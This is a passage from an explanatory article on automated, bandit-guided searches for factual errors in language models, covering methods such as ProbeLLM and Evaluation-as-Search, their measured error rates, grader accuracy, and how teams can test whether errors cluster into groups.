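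Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the source paragraphs and found every answer correct. The search produced an average error rate of 38% across eight models, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier method. Using random paragraphs barely raised the error rate over 20 rounds. Writing the 20,000 questions for a run cost about $30, and the tested models' answers cost between $0.35 and $48. But the starting paragraphs limit where the search goes, and Song and colleagues had little success predicting errors elsewhere. A small model trained on the errors already found was less than 70% accurate.

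ProbeLLM gives its question writer a web search tool and a program for running code, so that it can work out and verify the answers. Its search branches from each question to variations on the same topic or to a new topic, and a bandit rule favours branches that have produced many errors or had few attempts. Llama-3.1-8B got 71% to 90% of the questions wrong, depending on which dataset supplied the starting questions. With an earlier method, AutoDetect, its error rates were 38% to 67%. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 36% to 46% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong.

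Private documents need different evidence. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested assistants that answer questions about meetings, using the transcript to check the answers. Their groups are kinds of mental task, such as recalling who said something or listing every decision. Each group has a score of

average reward + √(ln N / k)

where N is the total number of questions and k is the number in that group. A near miss earns half a point. One language model plans which groups to try, and another writes the questions. A third grades the answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness without knowing what the search was trying to find. A grade of 3 or below on either counts as a failure, so the search can also find omissions.

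This search found failures in 7.1% of its questions, compared with 2.9% of random ones. GPT-5.2-chat failed 5.2% of the time and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini 15.3%. Over 60% of failures were overconfident paraphrases, unjustified numbers or statements attributed to the wrong speaker. When Khairy and colleagues tested the grader, 85% of the answers it flagged were real failures, and it caught 81% of the failures. But the test set contained many deliberately spoiled answers. When failures are rarer, false alarms can make up a larger share of the flags and draw the search towards groups where nothing is wrong.

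As with paid searches, these figures aren't error rates for ordinary use. They also include every wrong answer, whether or not the model was confident. To find confident errors, a team would have to apply its own risk score to the results and keep the errors rated as low risk. The team could then search its reports for similar claims.

### From failures to patterns

Language models can also describe what a group of errors has in common. ProbeLLM gives a language model a few typical errors from the group, errors at the group's edge, and the most similar questions that the tested model got right. The correct answers help keep the description from becoming too broad. The lawyers searching for errors about *Chevron* could use the same technique by recording which sentences about the case were correct.

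Huang and colleagues found 11 groups of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with two and four, respectively, from existing tests. A few patterns can account for many errors. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), three simple text filters caught 51.7% of the errors that Qwen-7B made in MLIR, a format for computer code. One filter, which looked only for three operations that don't exist, matched 35% of the errors. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites the ErrorAtlas catalogue, which sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, a few of them common and many rare.

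Developers can use the patterns to retrain a model. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) uses a bandit algorithm to choose which groups of failures to include in the next round of training. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, examples written by GPT-3.5 reduced the confident errors of two text classifiers by 22.4% on average, compared with 15.8% for examples written by people. The classifiers used BERT and Llama 2, which are small, old models.

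### When a search does no better than chance

Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a bandit can't beat random selection if every group has the same share of errors. Some errors, such as isolated slips in copying numbers, may have no common cause, so finding one doesn't help find others. In ProbeLLM, between 32% and 50% of the failures fitted no group, depending on the model. The 20 filters for Qwen-7B did somewhat better, but together they still missed about a quarter of its errors.

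Errors can also share a cause that the grouping hides. Suppose the team with the legal report groups its 800 unchecked claims into six chapters of about 133 claims each, and each chapter contains one of the six errors about *Chevron*. Each error raises its chapter's error rate by less than one percentage point, which is too little for any realistic number of checks to detect. Grouping by legal topic would put the six errors together, but the group would also include correct claims about what courts decided before 2024. The search would have to separate statements of current law from history to reveal the pattern.

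A team can test its grouping after the first hundred or so checks by counting the errors in each group, then repeatedly shuffling the checked claims among groups of the same sizes and recounting. If the real errors are no more concentrated than the shuffled ones, the team should try a different grouping or use the remaining checks on a random sample. But with only five errors in 100 checks, the test will often miss a real pattern, so a team that produces many similar reports should pool the results from those reports before giving up on a grouping.
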